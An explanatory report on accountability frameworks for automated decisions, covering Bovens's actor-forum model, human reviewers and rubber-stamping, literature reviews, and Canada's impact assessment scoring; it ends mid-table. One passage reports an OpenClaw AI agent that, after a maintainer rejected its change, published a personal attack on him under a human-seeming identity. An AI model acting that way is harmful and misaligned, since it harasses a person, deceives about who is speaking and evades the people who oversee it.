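# Accountability for algorithmic decision-making: frameworks, human oversight and what reviewers can check

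## What accountability for an automated decision means

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that someone else uses to make one. Public bodies use such systems to check benefit claims, direct police patrols and advise judges on bail. Companies use them to sort job applicants and approve credit. Many systems use machine learning to work out their rules from past data, while others follow rules that people wrote. Busuioc observed in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that in government the software usually advises and a person decides. A 2020 survey cited in Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* found that 45 percent of 142 US federal agencies had experimented with machine learning.

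When an automated decision goes wrong, the person affected will want to know who is accountable for it. Lawmakers and companies mostly respond by naming a human who is supposed to check the software, but that person may lack the time, information, skill or authority to do so. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns that adding a person does not in itself improve outcomes, and that organisations should not use that person to deflect accountability.

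### Actor and forum

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens proposed this narrow definition because the word had become a vague term of praise. He traces accountability back to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to declare what they owned, and royal agents listed and valued it in the Domesday Books. Now citizens call the authorities to account instead.

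Bovens had European institutions in mind, but Wieringa adapted his definition to algorithms in 2020. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on language models, still builds on it.

In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency buys software from a vendor. The software processes 10,000 claims and recommends whether the agency should pay or stop each one. A caseworker signs every decision. An agency head runs the programme, a public auditor examines it, and a tribunal hears appeals. One claimant, whose payments have stopped, wants to know why.

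The *actor* can be a person or an organisation, so the agency, its head and the vendor all qualify. The *forum* must be a specific person or body, so an agency that publishes a leaflet about its software has informed the public but has not faced a forum. The actor must also be under an *obligation*, which may be formal, like a duty to appear before a tribunal, or informal, like the pressure to hold a press conference.

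*Explanation and justification* require the agency to go beyond providing data and say what it did with the claim and why that was right. *Questioning* means the tribunal can then ask, for example, why the agency ignored a doctor's letter. *Judgement* is the tribunal's finding on whether the decision was sound.

Bovens had the most trouble with *consequences*. He thought accountability required more than reporting and debate, which some scholars considered enough, because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from handing over information at no risk. But he chose the looser word "consequences" because "sanctions" would have excluded ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. The consequences can come from somebody other than the forum, and they need not be bad.

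Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, asks whether the software itself could be the actor, and complains that people today mostly cannot question an AI system, discuss anything with it or sanction it. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, reports an argument by Floridi and Sanders that a system can be accountable without being responsible, since people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. For Busuioc, the actors are the people who supply, adopt and use the system. That seems the better reading of Bovens, because deleting the benefits software would change next year's recommendations, but someone would still have to justify stopping this claimant's money.

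### Who answers to whom, and what each can see

The vendor is a *provider*, the organisation that builds or sells a system, and the agency is a *deployer*, the organisation that uses it to make decisions. The six parties would typically stand roughly as follows.

| Party | Owes an account to | Can demand one from | Can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The agency, under the contract | Its own suppliers | The model, its training data and test results; little of what happens to claimants |
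| Agency head | The minister and parliament, the auditor, the tribunal | The vendor and agency staff | Totals, costs and the vendor's reports; few individual files |
| Caseworker | Managers, up to the agency head | Hardly anyone | One file at a time, the recommendation, perhaps a score |
| Auditor | Parliament | The agency | Samples of files and logs; the model only if the contract allows it |
| Tribunal | Higher courts | The agency, about one case | One claimant's file and whatever evidence the parties bring |
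| Claimant | The agency, for the truth of the claim | The agency, mainly by appealing | The decision letter |

Bovens distinguishes five kinds of forum, most of which apply here. Parliament is a political forum, the tribunal a legal one and the auditor an administrative one. A professional body would be a forum for a caseworker who belonged to a regulated profession. Claimants and their associations form a social forum, the weakest of the five, because they can often complain but seldom impose consequences. Audit offices also usually cannot compel an agency to change, and depend on a parliament or minister to act on their reports.

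These forums apply different standards, which Bovens describes as the problem of many eyes. Parliament may ask whether the software saved money while the tribunal asks whether one decision was lawful, so an agency can satisfy one and fail the other. Lechterman gives the example of the World Bank, which is closely accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. In the benefits case, the vendor might meet every term of its contract and the agency head might satisfy the minister without anyone giving the claimant a reason for the decision.

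At ten minutes a file, the caseworker would need nearly 1,670 hours to review 10,000 files, about a year of full-time work. If the agency allows only a month, the signatures cannot all represent ten-minute reviews. An auditor would need records to find out how long the reviews took. *Accountability Capture* (2025) treats any record-keeping as potential support for accountability, provided that the records help an actor give an account to a forum. A log containing only the word "approved" would help very little, but the auditor could tell a ten-minute review from a ten-second one if the log showed when the caseworker opened and signed each file.

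### Transparency, explainability and liability

People often use accountability as a synonym for one of its neighbours, and the difference matters most to the claimant.

*Transparency* means that information is available. Forums need it, but Bovens and Busuioc both hold that it is not sufficient, because information can be public without anyone being responsible for judging it. If the agency published the software's full code and parameters, the claimant could do nothing with them. Pamuk argues that such disclosure mainly empowers AI experts from private companies, who become intermediaries answerable to nobody.

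*Explainability* concerns whether people can understand how a system reached an output. A popular technique, the counterfactual explanation, identifies a change in the inputs that would have reversed the result. For example, the claimant's payments would have continued if their savings had been £500 lower. This is useful, particularly if the savings figure is wrong. But as Pamuk points out, the claimant does not learn the overall reasons for the decision or how reliable the procedure is, and has to accept the explanation on authority because whoever designs it chooses which change to mention. Pamuk argues that governments should instead justify the whole system in terms the public can follow and by standards set through politics. Here the agency would have to defend counting savings at all and state how many wrongly stopped claims it accepts in order to catch one wrongly paid.

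Busuioc puts more weight on the model and recommends that public bodies prefer interpretable models to opaque ones, since officials need to understand a system to explain its results to citizens. This would help a caseworker handling an individual case, but it doesn't answer Pamuk's objection, because an interpretable model can still apply a threshold that nobody has defended.

*Liability* is the obligation to compensate, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, distinguish from accountability, the obligation to answer for what happened. Either can exist without the other. An insurer might pay the claimant's losses without anyone explaining the decision, and an ombudsman might obtain a full explanation but no money. Chaturvedi and colleagues dismiss liability without accountability as "punishment without proof". Cooper and colleagues view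 strict liability, under which a party pays even if nobody has shown fault, more favourably because it moves the cost of bad luck from victims to those best placed to prevent the harm.

*Control* is also closely related to accountability, and it matters directly for human checking. Bovens treats accountability as one of several forms of control, and one that mostly happens after the event. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also places it mostly after the event, even where a forum monitors an actor as it works. A caseworker who stops a bad recommendation before it takes effect is exercising control. Because the caseworker belongs to the agency and is therefore part of the actor, having them sign the decisions does not provide a forum.

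### Four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability, and identified four barriers to it. She was concerned about harms for which nobody accepts responsibility, sometimes because people are honestly unsure who is responsible and sometimes because they are evading it. In 2022 Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited the four barriers to examine how machine learning had affected them.

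**Many hands.** Companies build software in teams, using components from other companies, and run it on hardware that can also fail. When harm follows, the person nearest to it may not have made the decisive choice. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* applies this to a radiation therapy machine that had two prominent software errors, a failed microswitch and fewer safety features than earlier versions. With several contributing faults, everyone involved could reason that their own part had been small.

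Machine learning adds people to the chain behind a decision. Cooper and colleagues trace it from those who define the problem and choose the data, through those who train and compare models, to those who monitor the result in use. Developers also build on models that another company trained for general purposes. In the benefits case, the caseworker who signs did not choose what the software predicts or the score at which it recommends stopping a claim. One of the vendor's analysts may have trained it to predict which claims past caseworkers stopped, mistakes included, and someone at the agency may then have set the score.

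Programmers have long described bugs as inevitable, so nobody takes the blame for them. Cooper and colleagues suggest that in 1996 this could be simply an excuse. It is harder to dismiss for machine learning, where some error is inherent in the method. They imagine a skin cancer detector that is 94 percent accurate. If the benefits software had the same accuracy, 600 of its 10,000 recommendations in a year would be wrong even if everything worked as promised. The vendor could then describe the claimant's case as one of the expected errors. It could say much the same if accuracy fell to 85 percent, although the cause may be negligence or a change in the population of claimants that nobody was monitoring.

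**Blaming the computer.** People who can blame a machine tend to stop looking for who is responsible. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which is part of the cause but has no intentions. Cooper and colleagues argue that mathematics now provides a more respectable version of the excuse. Somebody has to judge that an error rate of, say, 6 percent is acceptable, and somebody has to choose how to divide the errors between people wrongly cut off from benefits and people wrongly paid them. But if the vendor guaranteed that rate and the software stays within it, the rate can start to look like a fact of nature instead of a choice. People can also blame chance. Training the same model on the same data in a different order can give different results, so a borderline claimant's income might depend on the order of the records.

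**Ownership without liability.** In the 1990s, software companies strengthened their property rights while disclaiming responsibility in their licences. Cooper and colleagues find the same pattern in vendors that cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors away from their systems. They also describe "the human user as scapegoat", in which the owner blames the person operating the system, and give Tesla's response to accidents involving its Autopilot as an example. The benefits vendor could do this with one contract clause stating that all recommendations are advisory and that the agency's staff make every decision. The caseworker would then be blamed for decisions based on a model that neither they nor the auditor could see.

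Researchers still use the list. *Follow the Norm* (2026) gives nearly the same one for current AI, but replaces ownership without liability with organisational incentives against transparency. Cooper and colleagues do not think the barriers are permanent. Computer scientists mostly treated discriminatory outputs as a fault to correct, rather than dismissing them as bugs or as an inherent property of the method. New debugging tools can likewise make a once unavoidable error preventable, so that making it is careless.

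### Three people who all get called reviewers

Policies on automated decisions use the word "reviewer" for people with quite different jobs.

An *overseer* watches the system as a whole and intervenes when it goes wrong. The EDPS describes human oversight as actively monitoring a system's operations and evaluating its decisions, with the ability to step in. At the benefits agency, the overseer would have figures for all 10,000 claims, and could notice that the software was stopping unusually many claims from seasonal workers and suspend the software. The overseer could not tell from those figures which workers had wrongly lost money.

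A *case reviewer* examines a single output. This may be the caseworker, before the decision takes effect, or a colleague who reconsiders the decision after a complaint. Online platforms often have only the second kind of reviewer. Verfassungsblog (2025), for example, describes content moderation in which software may make the first decision and qualified staff look at it afterwards. A case reviewer can spot a missing payslip, but working file by file they will probably not see the pattern among seasonal workers. An agency that also makes the caseworker its overseer, without providing any totals, has an overseer in name only.

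A system has a human *in the loop* if no decision takes effect until a person acts, and a human *on the loop* if it proceeds by itself while a person watches and can step in.

Neither arrangement guarantees that the person exercises judgement. A caseworker may *override* the software, deciding differently from its recommendation, or *rubber-stamp* it, approving the output without examining it. *Automation bias* falls between the two and is the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong. If an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS considers the decision in effect automated, regardless of who signed it. Lawyers use the test of *meaningful human involvement* to distinguish real judgement from a formal sign-off.

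An *outside examiner*, such as the auditor or the tribunal, is outside the organisation that uses the system. The tribunal hears one case, while the auditor may sample hundreds. Busuioc argues that anyone examining a mixed decision, made partly by software and partly by a person, has to look at both how the system arrived at its recommendation and what the official did with it. An auditor who tests only the software would miss a caseworker who approves every recommendation, and one who reads only the signed files would find 10,000 apparently human decisions and might never learn how many of them the software had in effect made.

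## What systematic reviews of the accountability literature found

Computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and scholars of public administration write about accountability for automated decisions, often using different terms. A systematic review surveys a literature by a published procedure, so readers can see which databases the reviewers searched, what search terms they used, and why they excluded papers. The method comes from medicine, where reviewers can often pool the results of similar trials. Reviewers of the accountability literature usually have no results to pool, because many of the papers are arguments or proposals.

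### Wieringa's map of the field

In *What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (2020), Wieringa collected 242 English-language articles from 2008 to 2018 and treated 93 of them as the core. The phrase "algorithmic accountability" had only recently come into use, so a search for it would have missed much of the relevant work.

Wieringa (2019) described a way around this in *Doing a systematic review/meta analysis on fuzzy phenomena*. Wieringa started with 27 articles already known to be relevant, mapped which of their keywords appeared together, and used the strongest pairings for a trial search, which returned 2,076 English-language results in one database. Wieringa kept the 114 that were clearly relevant, mapped their keywords, and built the final search from those. The second round was supposed to dilute any bias in the original 27, but 25 of the 114 articles had no keywords.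 Legal articles lacked them more often than others, so lawyers' vocabulary had less influence on the search. Wieringa accepted this because the final search also covered titles and abstracts. Nearly every line of that search also required the word "algorithm" or a variant, which may be a bigger gap, because psychologists who study how pilots and plant operators supervise automation mostly use other words.

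Wieringa then sorted the articles' arguments by the parts of Bovens's definition: the actor, the forum, the relation between them, the account and the consequences. On actors, Wieringa distinguished decision makers, developers and users, and reported an argument that developers are more accountable the more choices they withhold from users. By that reasoning, the benefits vendor would be more accountable if it fixed the score at which payments stop than if it let the agency choose. On forums, many authors wanted new regulators or auditors, but few said what these should look like. Some doubted that judges and lawyers had the expertise to question a complex system.

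Wieringa drew on this material to define algorithmic accountability as a "networked account" of a system, given across the stages of its life. Later researchers have widely used this definition. In the network, several actors answer to several forums, each actor for part or all of the system. The vendor might explain the model to the agency, while the agency head defends the choice of threshold before parliament. Wieringa also wanted the account to be modular, with most effort going to systems that substantially affect people, because examining every algorithm rigorously would take too many resources.

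The most useful part for human checking is the demand that an account state how far people are involved. Wieringa included systems with a human in the loop, on the loop and *out of the loop*, the last meaning that nobody oversees the decision. But the benefits agency could truthfully report a human in the loop even if its caseworker approved every file without reviewing it. Wieringa's method could not show how common that is, because it organised scholars' arguments about what should happen.

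### Audits of machine behaviour

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) built on Wieringa's review but covered only algorithm audits, defined as empirical studies that tested a publicly used system for harmful behaviour. A search of the Scopus database returned 506 records. Removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts left 87 candidates. Bandy added 36 from citations and other sources and ended with 62 audits. Many of the additions dated from 2015 or earlier, which suggested to Bandy that the keyword search had favoured recent work.

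Of the 62 audits, 29 concerned distortion, mostly of what people see online, and 21 concerned discrimination. Search engines were the most common target, with 25 studies, followed by advertising systems with 12 and recommendation systems with eight. These counts probably reflect how easy the systems are to access as much as how much harm they do. Researchers can collect search results automatically, or write "sock puppet" programs that pose as users, without the company's help, but they can't examine a benefits agency's internal software this way.

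Bandy also classified each study by the type of harm it was about. On a first sample of 12 studies, Bandy and a second coder agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.42 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance). They revised the categories and agreed completely on another 12.

Bandy's exclusions matter more here than the categories. Bandy excluded nine papers because they studied how people experience or perceive a system, and 13 because the system was not public-facing. These exclusions were reasonable for a review of machine behaviour, but they would also rule out a study of whether caseworkers notice bad recommendations. The 62 audits are good evidence that systems in real use do harm, but Bandy did not select them to show whether a person checking the outputs would have prevented that harm.

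### What public bodies did with the tools

Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*, studied what happened after public bodies adopted audits, ethics boards, training and similar measures. They searched the Dimensions database in March 2024, found 1,301 documents, read 89 in full and kept 21 empirical studies. They used realist synthesis to trace how a measure in one setting provoked a response and led to a result, and then compared that chain with others, rather than testing whether the measure works on average.

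Gagua and colleagues identified 75 interventions, in which they recorded accountability as an intended outcome 14 times and a failure of accountability as an unintended outcome 28 times. These tallies depend on what the researchers in each case study chose to report, so they can't be read as a failure rate. The comparisons between settings are more informative. In Spanish and Dutch cases, where regulation and capacity were stronger, audits led organisations to anticipate requirements and supported accountability and fairness, though they also added work or pushed responsibility outside the organisation. In a Finnish case with a fragmented organisation, audits made the system look more open to outsiders without making anyone more accountable. Impact assessments tended to help at the design stage and then lose their effect as organisations put documentation ahead of action.

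Training also had mixed results, which is a problem for policies that rely on a trained reviewer. It helped some staff interpret a system's output, but in three of the studies it sometimes increased reliance on the AI and weakened oversight. Explanations could have the same effect when staff lacked the knowledge to interpret them. So if the benefits agency taught its caseworker what each score meant and added an explanation to every recommendation, the caseworker might become more willing to approve the recommendations.

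Oversight bodies needed authority as well as knowledge. An ethics board for AuroraAI, a Finnish public service programme, brought different disciplines together, but it started too late to have much influence. Oversight worked better at an employment service, where experts validated the system every quarter and improved its fairness. Gagua and colleagues also found that technical staff often defined what an audit or impact assessment covered. They call the result "code-level bureaucracy", in which developers use code and parameters to make choices that officials once made about individual cases. In the benefits agency, these choices may remove much of the caseworker's discretion before the first file arrives.

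These explanations are plausible, but 21 studies are too few to establish them firmly. The studies rarely described mechanisms explicitly, so Gagua and colleagues often had to infer them, and they do not claim to have shown causation. They counted nine of the studies as Scandinavian. The paper gives the number of internal-governance interventions as both 24 and 25, but only 25 fits the total of 75.

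### Four gaps in the work on language models

Language models produce fluent text whether or not evidence supports it, which makes a reviewer's job harder. Chaturvedi and colleagues searched five databases for peer-reviewed papers published between January 2022 and March 2026. Their search required a term for language models or generative AI, a term such as "accountability", "oversight" or "audit", and the name of a sector or use such as healthcare or the public sector. They narrowed 4,512 records to 122 studies and also read 12 regulatory and standards documents. Only 28 of the studies were empirical case studies, while 39 were conceptual papers or surveys, 33 concerned technical mechanisms and 22 dealt with regulation or governance.

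Chaturvedi and colleagues identified four gaps, one of which is that human oversight is *under-specified*. Papers refer to a human in the loop without stating what that person reviews, when, with what information and with what authority to overrule the system. Chaturvedi and colleagues cite Ben Green's 2022 survey of 41 policies on human oversight, among other works. They found repeated warnings in the literature that review turns into rubber-stamping when reviewers have too much to do or the text they review is fluent enough. They recommend giving reviewers the evidence behind an output, information about its uncertainty and clear criteria for judging it, and comparing the expected volume of reviews with the reviewers' stated capacity. The benefits agency could make this comparison before buying the software to find out whether one caseworker is enough.

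There are also *no shared metrics* for accountability. Chaturvedi and colleagues examined eight public test resources and found that they covered output properties such as factual accuracy, bias and security. None measured whether a review was substantive or whether an organisation changed anything after an incident. The researchers suggest using the override rate and the time spent on each review as indicators of oversight. Both are worth recording, but neither is enough. A caseworker who overrides 1 percent of recommendations may have excellent software or may not be reading the files, and the agency can tell which only if it knows which recommendations were wrong.

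The *disconnection between disciplines* helps explain why nobody has developed better measures. Technical researchers measure hallucination and bias, while governance researchers write about roles, committees and duties. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that mechanisms close to the model, such as logging and the retrieval of documents to support an answer, were the most mature. Oversight and redress were less mature, although regulators had written some of their most detailed requirements about oversight and monitoring after release. The abstract gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have applied, but the EU postponed them, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits.

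The last gap is *little empirical evaluation*. Few studies tested whether oversight stopped harmful outputs, most studies of oversight relied on simulated conditions, and researchers rarely measured override rates in real use. This gap is the most important of the four for anyone relying on a human check, but the evidence for it is weaker than it should be. Chaturvedi and colleagues don't say how many studies "few" means, and one of the two works they cite at that point dates from 2020, before the period their search covered. They also excluded systems that preceded language models, which would rule out experiments in which people check simpler risk scores, so their finding does not cover all research on human review.

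They acknowledge other limits. Their protocol was unregistered, and they covered only English-language work and missed general work on accountability that named no sector. Still, they regard the four gaps as specific and tractable, and turn them into requirements for a layered framework that assigns documents, reviews and powers to named actors. They do not claim to have shown that the framework works. It also assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, but an AI agent that carries out a series of actions by itself may finish before a reviewer sees anything.

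### Can accountability be unachievable?

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) makes a more pessimistic argument, with such agents as its main example. It argues that accountability is unachievable in some arrangements regardless of effort, and objects to treating failures of accountability as barriers that better standards, audits and institutions can remove.

Nguyen and colleagues start from Bovens's definition, which assumes that somebody can occupy the position of the actor. They compare this position to that of a company director. Expertise alone doesn't make someone a director, because an institution has to confer the status, and it does so on people it expects to be capable of the role. If an arrangement of people, software and institutions contains nobody capable of being the actor, the forum has no one to question, however hard people try within that arrangement.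 Nguyen and colleagues call this "constitutive" unaccountability because the arrangement makes accountability impossible, rather than merely causing it to fail.

To find out when this happens, they searched Scopus for papers that combined AI or algorithms with variants of the word "unaccountable". They selected 15 papers from the 472 results and further citation searches. They also reanalysed 27 interviews from another project, with 13 technical, seven legal and seven sociotechnical specialists. From the papers and interviews, they identified 20 conditions and turned each into a diagnostic question. One question is whether the person formally responsible has the authority to intervene, and another is whether human oversight can keep up with the system's speed, scale or complexity. One condition, that people building or operating AI had no contact with the standards meant to guide them, came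 up only in the interviews.

Applied to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, the questions revealed 17 of the 20 conditions. In one incident, after a maintainer of a widely used programming library rejected a change proposed by an OpenClaw agent, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. It used an identity that seemed human, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it.

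The opposing view, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to Cooper and colleagues among others, is that reform can overcome the barriers. Much of the disagreement disappears when Nguyen and colleagues grade their own conditions by whether they can be resolved. Existing measures, such as clearly allocating responsibility inside an organisation, can resolve some of them. Most of the others would require new rules, different liability or changed incentives, which Nguyen and colleagues consider possible in principle. Accountability is strictly unachievable only where nothing that could fill the actor's position has the necessary capacities. Their example is software, which cannot experience punishment or remorse.

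That narrower claim is convincing, but it does not apply to most automated decisions. Supporters of reform can accept that software will never answer for itself and still demand an account from the vendor and the agency. The wider phrase "regardless of effort" is true mainly because the arrangement is treated as fixed. If the benefits agency denies its caseworker the power to override, the caseworker cannot change the outcome, however diligent, but the agency could grant that power at any time. OpenClaw is a harder case, but even there, a duty to register agents might have given the maintainer someone to question. Nguyen and colleagues note that the operator had deployed the agent without registration.

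Adopting standards and audits is not enough to secure accountability either. The same kind of audit supported accountability in Spain and the Netherlands but failed to secure it in the Finnish case. Some organisations also gain from being hard to hold to account. Nguyen and colleagues suggest sanctions large enough to outweigh those gains, but expect the organisations that benefit to resist them. Their argument is useful in practice for identifying wasted effort, such as sending a reviewer on a course when the problem is that the reviewer lacks authority.

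Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited. They used one database and a small set of papers, the interviews were not designed to explore these conditions, and the results may not apply to healthcare or criminal justice. They describe OpenClaw as the most autonomous publicly documented system of its kind, so their choice of case may partly explain the score of 17. They did not work out which forum each condition disables, but they suggest that a regulator with the power to compel disclosure may succeed where public scrutiny fails.

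### How the searches shaped the answers

Each group of reviewers defined its subject in a way that made some findings likely and others almost impossible.

| Review | What a study had to do | What this tended to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Wieringa | Discuss algorithmic accountability, mostly using the word "algorithm" | Research on supervising automation in other terms |
| Bandy | Test the behaviour of a publicly used system | The people who check or use its outputs |
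| Gagua and colleagues | Report empirical work on AI in a public body | Private employers and lenders |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | Address accountability for language models in a named sector or use | Earlier software, including most risk scores |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Discuss AI or algorithms as "unaccountable" | Arrangements in which accountability worked |

The last row matters most for the claim that accountability is unachievable. Papers that describe AI as unaccountable will give many reasons why accountability fails, and few examples of agencies where a reviewer stopped a bad decision and a tribunal obtained a proper explanation. Nguyen and colleagues found some papers by following citations instead, but they started from papers chosen for the same theme.

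Although they searched differently, the reviewers nearly agree that consequences are the weakest part of the accountability relationship. In the articles Wieringa read, authors asked for stronger authorities but did not design them. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that their 122 studies covered enforcement and redress less often than any other aspect of accountability. Gagua and colleagues found that audits and assessments became symbolic where enforcement was weak. Nguyen and colleagues, drawing on the interviews, called the enforcement of consequences the critical bottleneck. Some of this agreement comes from a shared definition, since Wieringa, Chaturvedi and Nguyen all start from Bovens, who defined accountability to include consequences. Gagua and colleagues organised their evidence differently, so their finding is stronger support.

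The two reviews differ on training. Nguyen and colleagues recommend it because many practitioners do not know the standards exist, while Gagua and colleagues found that it sometimes made staff rely more on the system. Both could be right, since a course on legal duties may not teach staff to detect errors. Neither review shows which kind of training would improve caseworkers' decisions. Finding out would require comparing trained and untrained reviewers on cases where the correct answer is known.

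A review of mostly conceptual papers cannot supply such a comparison, however many papers it includes. If 50 authors warn about rubber-stamping and cite one another, the evidence for the problem may be no stronger. Counts of papers or passages also do not measure how often a problem occurs, as Nguyen and colleagues caution. In the 15 papers they reviewed, they coded 54 passages about the opacity of AI systems and only three about people who hold formal responsibility without real authority. The difference may show only that scholars find opacity more interesting.

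## What accountability frameworks require of organisations

Published accountability frameworks require organisations to produce documents, such as an impact assessment before launch, a log during use or an audit report afterwards. Canada's directive binds federal departments, the main American framework is voluntary, and some of the most detailed schemes are academic proposals. A complete record doesn't prove that a caseworker checked a recommendation properly, and proper checks can go unrecorded. The frameworks therefore differ mainly in how much an outsider could learn from the documents about the checks that took place.

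### Records from commissioning to investigation

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, start from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. A court checks whether the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, avoided the appearance of bias, and did not hand the decision over entirely to someone else. It generally does not judge whether the outcome was right. A court can mostly make these checks without understanding how a model works, as long as the organisation kept records of how people built and used it. Cobbe and colleagues call a process *reviewable* if it produces such records throughout. They recommend this approach to private companies too, though not the legal standards that apply to public bodies.

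They divide the process into four stages and twelve steps. At each step, the organisation works out who will be accountable to whom and keeps the records needed for that. At the benefits agency, the stages might look like this.

| Stage | Who mostly acts | What they would record | Who might need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Managers | Why the agency wants the software, the impact assessment, the contract | Parliament, the auditor |
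| Model building | Developers, with managers' approval | Where the claims data came from, what the model predicts, test results | The agency, the auditor |
| Decision-making | Managers and caseworkers | Inputs, outputs, what the caseworker saw and did, the letter to the claimant | The tribunal, the overseer |
| Investigation | Managers | Audit findings, repairs, what the agency disclosed and to whom | The auditor, parliament |

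The contract with a supplier affects what anyone can examine later. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the third party that supplied the system held protected intellectual property in it. They recommend that organisations make sure they can audit their suppliers or compel them to provide information.

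The frameworks' most important advice on human oversight is to record how people actually use the system, because daily practice often differs from written procedures. The benefits agency's manual may require the caseworker to read every file, but only a log of review times would show whether the caseworker had time to do so.

Keeping more records does not always help, because people sifting through too many may miss what they need. Cobbe and colleagues, following earlier work, call this "inadvertent opacity". They say information should be relevant to the forum, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to its readers. A tribunal hearing one appeal needs the claimant's data and the caseworker's reasons, and would gain little from the settings used to train the model. Detailed logs about claimants also create a privacy risk, since law enforcement agencies might take an interest in them.

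However, the requirement of proportionality lets organisations justify keeping fewer records. Cobbe and colleagues do not prescribe a minimum set, so an agency could decide that timing each review was excessive surveillance of its staff. They also argue for the framework without testing it in a working organisation, and they accept that transparency is of limited use unless someone has the power to act on what it reveals.

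### Audits inside the company

Reviewability mostly produces material for someone to examine later. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed that auditors inside the company that builds a system examine it before release, in a five-stage process. These auditors can see code, data and design discussions that a company would rarely show to outsiders.

1. *Scoping.* The auditors establish what the system is for, which principles it should meet and whom it might harm.
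2. *Mapping.* They identify the people who are building the system or have a stake in it, and interview some of them.
3. *Artifact collection.* They gather the project's documents. These include datasheets, which describe where a dataset came from and what it contains, and model cards, which describe a model's intended use and measured performance.
4. *Testing.* They try to make the system fail and look at how it performs for different groups of people.
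5. *Reflection.* They compare the results with the principles, rank the risks, and write a plan for reducing them and a summary report.

Testing might show the benefits vendor that its software recommends stopping far too many seasonal workers' claims, and the vendor could correct this before any agency bought it. But the vendor's auditors would test the software without the caseworkers. A 6 percent error rate might be tolerable if caseworkers caught most of the errors, but the vendor can't know whether they will.

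Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit. Unless the organisation publishes the audit's summary report, the main readers will be the managers who want to launch the product.

### How Canada turns answers into an impact level

An impact assessment is a structured written examination of a system's likely effects, which an organisation usually completes before using the system. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, covered three such forms: one for US federal agencies, a template that Microsoft released in June 2022, and the Canadian government's. A Canadian department must publish its results, and the impact level from the assessment determines what else the department must do.

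The form is part of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 after a fourth review, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting an American risk framework to Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

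The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency. It covers software that only advises an official. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes the example of a system that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial to an officer, much like the benefits agency's software. The directive does not cover a program that merely applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18.

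The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire that a department completes at the start of the design phase. The department completes it again before launch to confirm that the answers match the system it built, then publishes this second version. The 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and another 41 questions about measures to manage the risks are worth up to 77 mitigation points. The tool's description gives the maximum for each area but not the points for each answer, so the benefits agency's scores in this table are assumptions.

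| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Benefits software (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 97 |

The benefits software's total of 97 points is 57 percent of the maximum. Scores up to 25 percent put a system at Level I (little or no impact), 26 to 50 percent at Level II (moderate), 51 to 75 percent at Level III (high) and 76 percent or more at Level IV (very high). The software would therefore be at Level III, but the agency can still reduce the score.

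A department deducts 15 percent from its risk score only if it earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points. With 61 of the 77 points (79 percent), the agency keeps its score of 97 and the software stays at Level III. One more point (81 percent) would lower the score to 82.45, or 49 percent of the maximum, which is Level II. Under the directive's 2023 text, a human had to make the final decision only at Level III and above, so that extra point would have removed the requirement.

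Departments earn mitigation points for consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, with credit available for measures such as an audit trail. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department that consulted nobody could still reach 62. The deduction for mitigation has a limited effect, because a system with more than about 100 risk points stays at Level III or above however many mitigation points it earns.

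A department can also lower its score by not knowing an answer, because under the instructions it should select the lowest-scoring option when an answer is unknown. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, where the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. It isn't cautious for the risk questions, where missing information can lower the risk score. Suppose the vendor keeps its model secret, and the agency's unknown answers take 14 points off the total. The software then scores 83 points, or 49 percent, and drops to Level II without any mitigation.

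The weights are debatable too. Data can contribute slightly more points than impact. A system that scored the maximum for impact and type of decision, and zero elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36 percent, which is Level II. No real system would score zero in every other area, but severe effects on claimants are not enough by themselves to trigger the stricter requirements.

### What each level requires

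In the version in force from April 2023 until the 2025 amendment, the main requirements were these.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
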